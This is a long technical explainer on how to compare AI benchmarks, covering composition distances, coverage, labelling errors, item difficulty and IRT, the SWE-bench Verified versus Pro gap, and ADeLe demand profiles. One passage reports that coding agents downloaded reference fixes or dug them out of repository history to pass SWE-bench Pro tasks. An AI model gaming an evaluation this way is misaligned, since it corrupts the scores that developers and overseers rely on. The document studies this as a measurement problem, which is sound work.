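For the earlier benchmarks A (70% science, 30% humanities) and B (25% and 75%), the distance is ½ × (|0.70 − 0.25| + |0.30 − 0.75|) = 0.45, so 45% of A's items would have to change category to match B's composition. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the benchmarks have no category in common.

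The distance also limits how much composition can change a model's score. If a model's accuracy in each category is the same on both benchmarks, the gap between its scores can't exceed the distance times the difference between its highest and lowest category accuracies. Model X got 60% in science and 80% in humanities, so the limit is 0.45 × 20 = 9 points, which is exactly the gap between its scores of 66 and 75. With more than two categories, the gap is usually smaller than the limit.

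Jensen-Shannon divergence is a common alternative. It compares each set of shares with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ × the sum of p log₂(p/m) + ½ × the sum of q log₂(q/m)

A category with a share of zero contributes nothing to its sum. The result again lies between 0 and 1, and for A and B it is 0.15. Software packages report different quantities under this name. SciPy, a popular Python library, uses natural logarithms by default and returns the square root, which gives 0.32 for the same shares. A published value is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

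Total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence differ most when a category is missing from one benchmark. Total variation distance is 0.10 both for a move from shares of 50/50 to 60/40 and for a move from 50/50/0 to 40/50/10. Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.007 in the first case and 0.054 in the second, and is therefore good for detecting content that only one benchmark has. Total variation distance is easier to use for explaining a score gap because it is directly linked to the score.

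Both measures also pick up chance differences, especially with many categories. If you draw two random sets of 100 items from a pool with six equally common subjects, the total variation distance between them will average about 0.13. With 64 equally common subjects, it will average about 0.43, almost as large as the distance between A and B. You can estimate how much of a distance is due to chance by combining the items of both benchmarks, splitting them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recomputing the distance, repeating the split a few hundred times.

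### Measuring coverage

Two benchmarks can have almost the same composition and both lack something important. Measuring coverage first requires a list of the subjects or skills that matter and, if possible, how much each one matters.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used GPT-5 to match tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to the job families and work activities in O\*NET, a database of US occupations. Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of 41 work activities (85.4%). Coverage depended little on a benchmark's size. GDPval, with 220 tasks, covered 47.8% of the job families, while WorkArena, with 16,833, covered 26.1%.

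A single task is enough to count in this measure. Legal work accounted for 0.3% of the 19,179 matches between tasks and job families, or about 58 matches across all the benchmarks, and management accounted for 1.4%. Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of US workers.

The result also depends on whether whole benchmarks or individual tasks are labelled. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) labelled whole benchmarks and found that 452 of them covered only 24 of the same 41 work activities. Wang and colleagues found 35 activities with a tenth as many benchmarks, probably in part because they looked at individual tasks. The number of benchmarks per activity can also be misleading. Nine of the 21 benchmarks listed for "assisting and caring for others" are versions of MMLU.

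Coverage is more meaningful when each category must have a minimum number of items. In school testing, for example, an exam needs at least six items on a standard to match it acceptably, according to the Michigan Assessment Consortium's *Webb Alignment Criteria*. Six items are too few to measure a model's accuracy, since three right answers out of six give a Wilson interval from 19% to 81%. Measuring an accuracy near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 items, and to within 5 points about 400. In its first ranking experiment, BenchHub merged subjects with fewer than 80 items and sampled up to 150 from the others, which is enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

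Suppose a company's programming work is 50% Python, 30% Java and 20% Go, and a benchmark has 400 Python items, 120 Java items and 8 Go items. If a language needs at least 100 items to count as covered, the benchmark covers two of the three languages and 80% of the work. Reporting both numbers along with the minimum is best, because a lower minimum always makes coverage look the same or better.

Claims that a category is absent need a separate check. Prandi and colleagues found only 17 questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats among 194,955, and none about evading human oversight. Their classifier agreed well with experts on a sample of 597 questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But if there really are only 17 questions about these threats, a random sample of 597 would include one only about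 5% of the time, so the check gives almost no information about how many the classifier missed. If it missed one question in a thousand, it would have missed 195. The study also left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, so a count of zero applies only to the six benchmarks it covered, not to AI testing in general.

### Searching for a use case

Fixed categories help little if your question is more specific than the categories. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for such questions. The user describes a use case in ordinary language, and the tool returns matching items from a database of about 70,000, taken from more than 20 benchmark suites.

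The search starts with a language model turning the description into three sample test questions in different formats, because benchmark items rarely name the skill they test. The tool then converts the sample questions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and finds the benchmark items with the most similar embeddings. Finally, a language model removes results that are clearly irrelevant.

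To look for gaps, Diddee and colleagues kept a skill fixed and changed one detail. For writing a function in Python, a model judged 86.7% of the retrieved items relevant, compared with 74.1% for C++, 47.8% for Rust, 34.6% for JavaScript, 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. The differences between types of fiction were smaller, from 75.9% for fantasy to 51.7% for historical fiction. A high "programming" score on these benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence that the tested model writes Go well.

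These percentages describe the search results and not the database. Once there are enough Python items to fill the results, adding thousands more won't change the 86.7%. A low percentage can also mean that the search missed items that exist, but this is less likely because a simple keyword search showed the same trends.

Relevance is also partly a matter of opinion. Ten practitioners rated results for 71 use cases, and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.10 to 0.29, depending on the type of use case), mostly because they disagreed about whether items were fully or only partly relevant. For use cases that already had a dedicated benchmark, the model's ratings averaged 0.88, while the practitioners' averaged 0.58. The items themselves are the most useful output. A team that can't find 20 good Go questions by searching and reading should write some before it relies on a coding score.

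### When the labels mislead

A classifier with good average accuracy can still distort a comparison if its errors differ between the two datasets. Suppose both benchmarks are half science and half humanities. On the first, the classifier labels 10% of the science items as humanities, so the measured science share is 45%. On the second, it labels 20% of the humanities items as science, so the measured share is 60%. The measured distance between the benchmarks is 0.15, even though the true distance is zero.

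The Bench-2-CoP classifier likely gave most of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, the same group of labels by mistake. It marked 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and exactly as many as tests of hallucination. It found no tests of harmful use in the other five benchmarks, including the one on social bias. Prandi and colleagues instead take the harmful-use result as a sign that the exam gives that risk high priority.

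The same study reports a clearer error in its own labels. The classifier assigned 9,502 questions to "process multiple modalities", meaning the use of images, sound or other media as well as text. Most were text questions that only described something visual, such as a geometry problem about a diagram. Many came from MMLU, which contains no images.

Classifier errors also vary by language. BenchHub's multilingual classifier labels the subject correctly for 80.4% of Dutch questions and 61.4% of Swahili ones in Global MMLU. Both sets are translations of the same 14,042 questions, so their true subject shares are identical, and any difference in the reported shares comes from classifier errors. Classifying translations of the same questions is an easy test to run before comparing datasets in different languages. BenchHub's English and Korean classifier also makes different mistakes in each language.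 It tends to miss life sciences and add "daily life" in English, and to miss economics and add "tradition" in Korean.

A hand-checked sample from each dataset can correct the shares:

corrected share of science = (share labelled science × fraction of those that really are science) + (share labelled otherwise × fraction of those that really are science)

In the imaginary case above, 60% of the second benchmark's items are labelled science. If a hand check finds that five sixths of those items are actually science and none of the other items are, the corrected share is 0.60 × 5/6 + 0.40 × 0 = 50%. The fractions come from a sample, so the corrected share also has sampling error, and the check needs extra items for rare categories.

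Two benchmarks with equal shares of each label can still contain different kinds of questions, even if every label is correct. For the use case "Hindu religion", BenchBrowser retrieved an item from HellaSwag in which the model has to continue a text on how to learn about ancient Hinduism. The dedicated benchmark on the subject asks which gods are associated with a flying elephant. For "solving puzzles", one item asks the model to count coloured objects on a desk, and another is a request for help with a crossword. A subject label would put both items in each pair in the same category, so the distance between the two benchmarks would be zero.

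Labels for skill and answer format would separate some of these pairs. Reading 20 or 30 random items from the same category of each benchmark side by side can show whether more labels are needed. If one set contains factual questions and the other contains requests for advice, the category is worth splitting. If the sets visibly differ only in difficulty, a finer subject label won't help.

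## Measuring how difficult the items are

Two sets of items can match in subject and format and still give very different scores, because one contains more hard items. For example, the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified come with human ratings of how long each would take an experienced engineer (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which breaks down scores by those ratings, shows that GPT-5 solved 84% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, 65% of those rated 15 minutes to an hour, and 26% of those rated one to four hours.

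GPT-5 scores 69% overall, partly because only 45 of the 500 tasks are rated as taking more than an hour. If the shortest band and the one-to-four-hour band swapped their shares of the tasks, the same accuracy in each band would produce an overall score of 51%. Telling these two versions of the benchmark apart requires difficulty metadata, a record of how hard each item is and where the rating came from.

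### Ways to record difficulty

| Record | Cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Author's rating | Almost nothing | Whom the author imagines taking the test |
| Share of people who succeed | About 100 people per item for a margin of 10 points | Who took the test, and under what conditions |
| Time a skilled person needs | An expert's review of each item for an estimate, or the full working time for a measurement | The expert's skill and familiarity with the material |
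| Share of models that succeed | Little if results for each item exist, otherwise a run of every model | The set of models, their software and settings |
| IRT estimate | The same results, plus statistical fitting | The set of models, and how well the formula fits them |

An author's rating of an item's difficulty is the least reliable measure, because nobody has to attempt it. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes its tasks as work that may take a professional hours or days, but gives no time for any single task.

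The share of people who succeed on an item measures its difficulty only for the people in the sample. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond. People from other fields would presumably do much worse, and the same questions would then count as very hard. Success rates also depend on test conditions. The reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large health study, allows two minutes for 13 questions, so a low success rate on a late question may only mean that few people reached it.

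Working time is a natural measure of difficulty for long tasks, but most published times are estimates. The time ratings for SWE-bench Verified seem too low, even though three experts reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate tasks (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites a check by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which engineers fixed six of the issues. The four rated under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the ratings, but the order of the time bands seems sound, since the average fix changes 5 lines in the shortest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour band.

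The share of models that solve an item is easy to measure and directly relevant to its difficulty, but it goes out of date quickly. On the 42 tasks rated one to four hours, the top five entries on Vals AI's leaderboard average 96% and the bottom five average 7%. The share also depends on the evaluation settings. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the agent software, test environments and token limits.

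This measure can also make an explanation circular. If an item is rated hard because a group of models failed it, its difficulty can't explain why those same models scored badly. Difficulty ratings used to explain a gap in scores should come from people or from models outside the comparison.

### The one-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each item from one table of right and wrong answers. Its simplest version has one parameter per item, the difficulty:

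P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P is the probability of a right answer. When ability equals difficulty, it is 50%. A model of ability 1 succeeds on 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 73% of items of difficulty 0, and on 1/(1 + exp(1)) = 27% of items of difficulty 2. The model would therefore score 46 points higher on a benchmark with only items of difficulty 0 than on a benchmark on the same subject with only items of difficulty 2.

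Software fits the formula by finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable. If every AI model has answered every item, the one-parameter model ranks the items in the same order as the share of AI models that solved them. IRT is more useful when AI models have answered different items, because its difficulty estimates account for the ability of the models that answered each item. For the same reason, researchers use it to put several benchmarks on one scale.

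Difficulty estimates change when the set of models changes, partly because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, so the analyst has to choose a zero, often the average ability of the models. If adding stronger models raises that average by 1, the estimated difficulty of every item falls by 1. Holding the difficulty of a few reference items fixed prevents this shift.

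Reference items don't help if the formula fits badly. The formula sets a model's log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal to its ability minus the item's difficulty, so moving from one item to another should change every model's log-odds by the same amount. Between the tasks rated under 15 minutes and those rated one to four hours, GPT-5's log-odds fall by 2.7. Claude Opus 5's fall by 1.7, as its success rate drops only from 98% to 90%. These figures are rough because each band mixes easier and harder tasks and the longer band has only 42 tasks. Still, a fit to models like GPT-5 would put the long tasks further from the short ones than a fit to models like Opus 5. Romero and colleagues object to IRT scales for AI partly because a population of models is a volatile reference point.

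### Where people and models disagree

Tasks that are hard for people are usually hard for models too. Of the 88 entries on Vals AI's leaderboard, 84 did worse on tasks rated as taking one to four hours than on those rated as taking under 15 minutes. Romero and colleagues also cite earlier work on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, in which models succeeded less often as the items got harder by measures that also predict human errors.

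The four exceptions are all among the top eight entries. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, failed 18 tasks, all rated at under an hour, and solved all 45 longer tasks.

For the best models, human time ratings no longer identify which tasks in this benchmark are hard. There are several possible reasons. An engineer may spend an hour finding the right place in unfamiliar code, while a model may know that code from training. Some long tasks may be tedious for people but not difficult for a model. And if a task's tests reject correct solutions, a strong model can fail it even if the fix is quick.

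### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Comparing the two is a good test of how far difficulty can explain differences in a model's scores. Both give an agent a real code repository and a description of a problem, then check the agent's changes with hidden tests, so a classifier would label both as software engineering.

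| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Repositories | 12, with nearly half the tasks from the web framework Django | 11, with at most 100 tasks from each |
| Languages | Python | Python, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript |
| Average size of fix | 11 to 17 lines | 107 lines in 4 files |
| Human time | A rating for each task, 91% of them under an hour | The authors' general description, "hours to days" |

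The average length of a fix in Verified depends on the sample and how lines are counted. Raykar (2025) gives a mean of 11 lines and a median of 4, while the fixes sampled in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) average about 17. Deng and colleagues found that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines, and they left such small edits out of Pro.

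*SWE-Bench Pro* reported that the best models solved about 23% of its tasks, compared with more than 70% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. But much of that gap came from limits on the runs. With a cap of 50 steps and $2 per task, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of Pro's public tasks and GPT-5 solved 25.9%. With looser limits, they solved 42.7% and 41.8% of the same tasks.

Five models have scores on both benchmarks with the same simple command-line scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which makes the comparison fairer. Other settings may still differ, because the Verified scores below come from Vals AI and the Pro scores from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard.

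| Model | Verified, all tasks | Verified, 15 min to 1 hour | Verified, 1 to 4 hours | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 82.0 | 82 | 52 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 78 | 43 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2 | 76 | 50 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 75 | 43 | 51.9 |
| Muse Spark | 74.4 | 73 | 40 | 55.0 |

The average gap is about 24 points, and difficulty could account for all of it. Every model's Pro score lies between its scores on the two longer bands of Verified. If 71% of Verified's tasks came from the one-to-four-hour band and the rest from the band below, the five models would average the same on Verified as on Pro. Nobody has published time ratings for Pro's tasks, though, so this shows only that the explanation is possible.

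The number of lines in a fix is a poor way to compare the difficulty of Pro and Verified. Pro's average fix is twice as long as the average in Verified's one-to-four-hour band, yet all five models did better on Pro than on that band. One likely reason is that Pro's tasks come with written requirements and the names of functions that the tests expect. When Deng and colleagues removed this help, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

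Difficulty alone can't explain the change in ranking. In the one-parameter model, two AI models that are equally good on one set of items are equally good on any other. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are within a point of each other on Verified, but GPT-5.4 leads by 13 points on Pro. Chance could account for a change of about 7 points. The rest must come from another difference between the benchmarks or the runs, such as Pro's three additional languages.

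Human time ratings also explain less of the gap between Verified and Pro for stronger models. Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro, according to figures that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents. On Vals AI's leaderboard, it scores 93% on the Verified tasks rated one to four hours, so a version of Verified made up entirely of such tasks would lower its score by only about 2 points of the 15-point gap. The effect could be larger, because there are only 42 of these tasks and the interval around the 93% runs from 81% to 98%. Pro may also contain much longer tasks, of which Verified has only three.

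### Leaked and faulty tasks

Some of the gap may exist because models have seen Verified's answers. In the February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model recited a complete fix. Memorization makes Verified look easier than it is, which widens the gap.

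The audit also covered 138 Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. For example, one task's tests import a function named "get_annotation", which doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

Claude Opus 5 nevertheless scores 97% on Verified, so it fails only 15 tasks and must pass at least 67 of the 82 that the auditors considered faulty. Either many of those tasks are fairer than the auditors thought, or the model knows or guesses details that aren't in the description. OpenAI saw signs that GPT-5.2 knew such details. In its written reasoning on one task, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter that Django added in a later version.

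OpenAI recommended Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken. Automated checks, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Some tests are too strict or check features that the description leaves out, which lowers scores. Others check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. Models can still pass some broken tasks, because Fable 5 fails only about 146 tasks and so must pass at least 54 of the 200.

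Other audits also found both tests that accept wrong solutions and tests that reject correct ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews 100 random tasks and reports that lenient tests are the most common problem. In one task, the tests require an "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of", so a correct solution fails. A reader who audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

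VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports error rates from Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark. On 30 random Pro tasks, an AI judge concluded that the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. If t is the share of tasks a model truly solves, those rates give

score = 0.76t + 0.085(1 − t)

For the five models in the table, the average Pro score of 55% would then correspond to a true success rate of 68%, and the gap with Verified would shrink from 24 points to 10. But these rates would cap every score at 76%, and Fable 5 scored 80%, so they can't hold for every model and task. The 10-point figure is therefore only an illustration. It also doesn't correct for Verified's own faults.

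Answers to Pro have leaked too. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the AI safety nonprofit CAIS, describes agents that downloaded the fix, as in Liu and Han's early runs, or found it in the repository's stored history. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub. The developers of *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a scientific AI model, also changed the official test environment to hide the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions this way. Unlike memorised answers to Verified, these leaks raise Pro scores and make the gap look smaller.

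The best remedy is to remove from both benchmarks the tasks that failed an audit, hide the stored answers, and rescore the models on the rest. Rating how long even 100 random Pro tasks take would then show how much of the remaining gap in scores comes from longer tasks.

### Units based on the world's population

Verified and Pro are hard to compare partly because they have no common unit of difficulty. Romero and colleagues propose one based on the share of all people in the world who could answer an item. If p is that share, the item's level is

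L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, an item that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the team estimated p with language models. They started with items from school tests, reasoning tests and other sources that publish human success rates. They gave a model each item, its success rate and a description of the people who took it, and asked for the success rate in the world population. For example, if 60% of a sample of 15-year-olds answer a question correctly and the model estimates 25% for the world, the question's level rises from 0.22 to 0.60.

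To check the method, the team had models predict the success rate of a full sample from the rate in one subgroup, such as younger people. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the best model was off by 3 percentage points on average, while the subgroup's own rate was off by about 7. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the models were off by 12 to 16 points. Their estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates, so the adjustment made the TIMSS figures worse. Extrapolating from a sample to all of humanity is a much bigger step than extrapolating from a subgroup to the full sample.

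The team also compared its estimates with existing difficulty levels, which a language model assigns from written rubrics, and found that the difficulty added by each level varies between abilities. For the amount of material an item involves, the best-fitting base was about 32, so each additional level divides the share of people who succeed by about 32. For comprehension, the base was about 1, so higher levels were hardly more difficult.

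A common unit would be useful, but this one isn't yet accurate enough to explain a gap of a few points. It would also be difficult to apply to programming. Most people can't fix a bug in Django, so nearly all tasks in both SWE-bench versions would be assigned high levels, and those levels would depend on guesses about the small minority who can.

### Ceilings and floors

A test can barely separate models if they solve nearly all of its items or fail nearly all of them. In the one-parameter IRT model, AI models with abilities of 4 and 5 score 98.2% and 99.3% on items of difficulty 0, and 38% and 62% on items of difficulty 4.5. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about 730 of the easier items but only about 30 of the harder ones. An item that every model solves adds nothing to the comparison, and IRT can't give it a finite difficulty without further assumptions.

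Verified has reached this ceiling. The top six entries on Vals AI's leaderboard score between 95.4% and 97.0%, a difference of eight tasks, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. In 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of Verified's tasks were invalid, which should limit a model that doesn't recall the expected answers to roughly 90% to 95%. Above that level, a higher score may reflect better recall rather than better programming.

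Benchmarks that are too hard cause the same problem for weak models. With the strict limits on Pro, GPT-4o solved 4.9% of the tasks and Qwen-3 32B solved 3.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce. An easier benchmark might separate them clearly.

Ceilings and floors also distort the gap between a model's scores on two benchmarks. For items of difficulty 0 and 2, the gap is 46 points for a model of ability 1 but only 10 points for a model of ability 4 or −2. A smaller gap for a newer model therefore doesn't mean the benchmarks have become more alike. It's better to compare the gaps of models with similar ability, or to measure the gap in log-odds, where it doesn't shrink in this way.

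Replacing a saturated benchmark with a much harder one solves the problem only if the new one has enough items. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) contains 20 very long tasks, and current coding agents solve fewer than 30% of them. If an agent solves 5 of the 20 with one attempt at each, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 11% to 47%.

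## Measuring which abilities the items demand

OlymMATH is a collection of olympiad-style mathematics problems, divided into an easy set and a hard set. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open reasoning model, solves 61.8% of the easy problems and 13.3% of the hard ones. A subject classifier would label every problem in both sets as mathematics, and a skill classifier would label them all as reasoning.

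Difficulty ratings would separate the two sets, but they wouldn't show why the hard problems are hard. Those problems could need harder logic, more obscure theorems or just more work. The reason matters when comparing models, because a model with weak knowledge may still be good at logic. A benchmark's demand profile records these requirements by showing, for each ability, what share of the items require each level of it.

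Two methods estimate which abilities a benchmark requires. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", uses a language model to rate how much of each ability an item requires. Benchmark Profiling damages parts of a model and checks which benchmark scores fall.

### From rubrics to a demand profile

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, preprint 2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026) introduced ADeLe, a method that uses 18 rubrics, one for each scale. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, and the last two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make an item harder without requiring more of any ability.

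Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example items per level. In one classic puzzle, the solver must predict where a child will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The levels are logarithmic. A random group of 1,000 people should almost certainly include someone who can answer a level 3 item, while a level 4 item requires a group of 10,000. Romero and colleagues' estimates suggest that in practice the steps may be less even, and that level 4 on one scale may be much harder than level 4 on another.

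GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. A benchmark's demand profile consists of 18 histograms, one for each scale, showing how many items are at each level. Each histogram is a composition whose categories are the levels, so the weighted-average formula for scores applies to it too.

To check the levels, five people rated a sample of items and then settled their differences through the Delphi method, a structured way of reaching consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index called r_WG, which is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for agreement no better than random. One passage of the preprint mistakenly calls this figure a correlation. Unlike a correlation, r_WG falls if GPT-4o rates every item a level too high. By the usual formula, 0.86 on a six-level scale means that the two ratings typically differ by about 0.9 of a level. Random errors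 of this size largely cancel out over hundreds of items, but consistent errors on one benchmark don't.

GPT-4o's large errors seem to be consistently too high. Zhou and colleagues report that among 900 ratings checked by people, GPT-4o's level was sometimes two or more above the human level, but never two or more below it. For the question "What are the results of fertilization?", people gave a level of 0 for knowledge of applied sciences, presumably because biology is a natural science, and GPT-4o gave a 4.

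The ratings are fairly stable otherwise. When GPT-4o rated 200 multiple-choice items again with the answer options in a different order, its agreement with its own earlier ratings was 0.92. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.83), and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B agreed less (0.74).

In OlymMATH's easy set, most problems are at level 3 for logical and quantitative reasoning. The hard set has many more at level 4 and a few at level 5. It also demands more abstraction and more monitoring of one's own thinking, while both sets demand a lot of mathematical knowledge. The hard set therefore does seem to require more reasoning.

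A profile can also change how we interpret a gap between two tests. RIMO has one set of olympiad problems with numerical answers and another that asks for proofs. Models scored lower on the proofs, and RIMO's developers attributed this to weak mathematical reasoning. But the profiles show that the proof set demands only moderately more reasoning, along with notably more written expression. The two sets also use different grading methods, which alone could change the scores.

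### Atypicality, volume and unguessability

Atypicality is a rating of how unlikely an item, or something like it, is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in other tests. It is meant to flag items that a model could answer from memory. GPT-4o can only guess the rating from the item's text, because it can't look up what another model was trained on.

Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to read and complete the item. Suppose one item asks for a single addition, and another asks for ten and counts as correct only if all ten are right. Both require the same level of quantitative reasoning. But if a model gets 95% of single additions right and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Someone who ignored volume might conclude that the model is bad at arithmetic.

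Unguessability is the percentage chance that a guess fails. A question with four options has an unguessability of 75, and a good open question has 100. Software computes unguessability from the number of options. It has no rubric because it isn't an ability a model can have more or less of.

Separating these features from the abilities helps show how developers made a benchmark harder. Adding steps, adding answer options and asking for deeper reasoning can all lower scores by the same amount, but only the last requires greater reasoning ability.

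### From success rates to an ability

A model's ability on each scale comes from its results on the rated items. To find its ability in, say, natural sciences, first sort the items by their level on that scale. At each level, discard items with a higher level on any other scale, because the model might fail those for another reason. Then compute the success rate at each level and fit a falling curve:

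P = 1 / (1 + exp(s × (demand − ability)))

P is the probability of success and s is the steepness of the curve. A model's ability is the demand level at which P is 50%. Item response theory uses the same type of curve, but here the difficulty comes from rubrics instead of other models' answers, so adding new models doesn't change it.

For Llama-3.1-405B, 3,785 of the 16,108 items remain for the natural-sciences curve, and the model's ability is 4.3. It solves about half the items at that level, a larger share of easier items and a smaller share of harder ones.

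The model's average on those 3,785 items is 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the 699 items at level 5 each appeared 500 times, the average would drop below 40%. The model's ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. This makes abilities easier to compare across benchmarks than scores.

This works only if items at the same level are otherwise similar. Suppose you replace level-4 science items that need almost no logic with ones that also need level-4 logic. The new items stay in the calculation, because their logic level isn't above their science level, but the model may fail more of them. Its measured science ability would then fall, even though the science demands are the same. The *Nature* version acknowledges that the result depends on how the demands are correlated in the items used.

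Ability estimates above 5 are also less certain because the battery has few items at level 5 or higher, so a strong model's success rate may never drop to 50%. The fit then relies on an assumption that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models tested, got 84% of the battery right, and current models are much stronger. Researchers can add higher levels to a rubric, but until there are enough items at those levels, ability estimates for the best models are mostly extrapolation.

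Ability profiles can suggest why the ranking of two models changes from one benchmark to another. Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B have similar scores on the whole battery, 68.3% and 69.8%. But in general, the large models have higher abilities on the knowledge scales, while the reasoning models do better in logic, quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information. Llama would therefore probably lead on a benchmark full of obscure facts, and the smaller reasoning model on one full of logic puzzles.

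The curves can also show whether a difference in demand is large enough to explain a gap in scores. On OlymMATH, typical reasoning demands rise by less than one level between the easy and hard sets, but the Qwen model's success rate fell by more than 48 points. Near the midpoint of Llama's natural-sciences curve, one extra level would reduce a success rate of 62% by only about 15 points. Zhou and colleagues say that the Qwen model's curve is steepest around the levels found in OlymMATH. Either that curve is several times as steep as Llama's, or other demands account for much of the drop.

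### Sensitivity and specificity

Zhou and colleagues use sensitivity and specificity to judge whether a benchmark measures what its developers say it does. A benchmark is sensitive if it has enough items at a wide range of levels on the scales it is meant to measure, and specific if its items place little demand on other scales. In medicine, by contrast, sensitivity and specificity are the shares of sick and healthy people, respectively, that a test identifies correctly.

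MATH500, a popular set of mathematics problems, has limited sensitivity because most of its items are at levels 2 and 3 for reasoning. A high score shows competent mid-level reasoning, but two models that differ only at level 5 would get similar scores. The Civil Service Examination benchmark lacks specificity. It is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but its items also place considerable demands on most other scales.

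*ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* combined both ideas into a validity percentage for 14 benchmarks. SciBench had the highest, at 40%, and nine benchmarks had 0%.

| Benchmark | Validity |
|---|---|
| SciBench | 40% |
| Omni-Math | 33% |
| ChemLLMBench | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro, LiveBench Math | 17% |
| Civil Service Exam, Data Analysis, LSAT, MedCalcBench, MenatQA, Reasoning, SAT, TempReason, TimeQA | 0% |

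The team doesn't give a formula with these results, but all the percentages fit this one:

validity = scales both claimed and measured / scales claimed, measured or both

The chart lists five scales for SciBench, and two out of five is 40%. The fraction would be two out of six for Omni-Math and one out of six for MMLU-Pro.

A benchmark can therefore get a low percentage even if it measures its claimed ability perfectly. If it claims to measure one ability but also requires five others, it gets 17%. Extra abilities are hard to avoid, because items that demand one ability tend to demand others too. Across the battery, the demand for abstraction has a correlation above 0.8 with two other scales. The formula also gives every extra scale equal weight, however small its effect on scores.

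The result also depends on how someone translates a benchmark's stated purpose into the 18 scales. MenatQA, TempReason and TimeQA test reasoning about time, but ADeLe has no scale for that, which may partly explain their 0%. MedCalcBench consists of medical calculations, yet the chart doesn't list applied sciences, the scale that includes medicine, as either claimed or measured. The battery has only 33 items from LiveBench's Data Analysis benchmark, all from one task, so the 0% for that benchmark is weak evidence about its other tasks.

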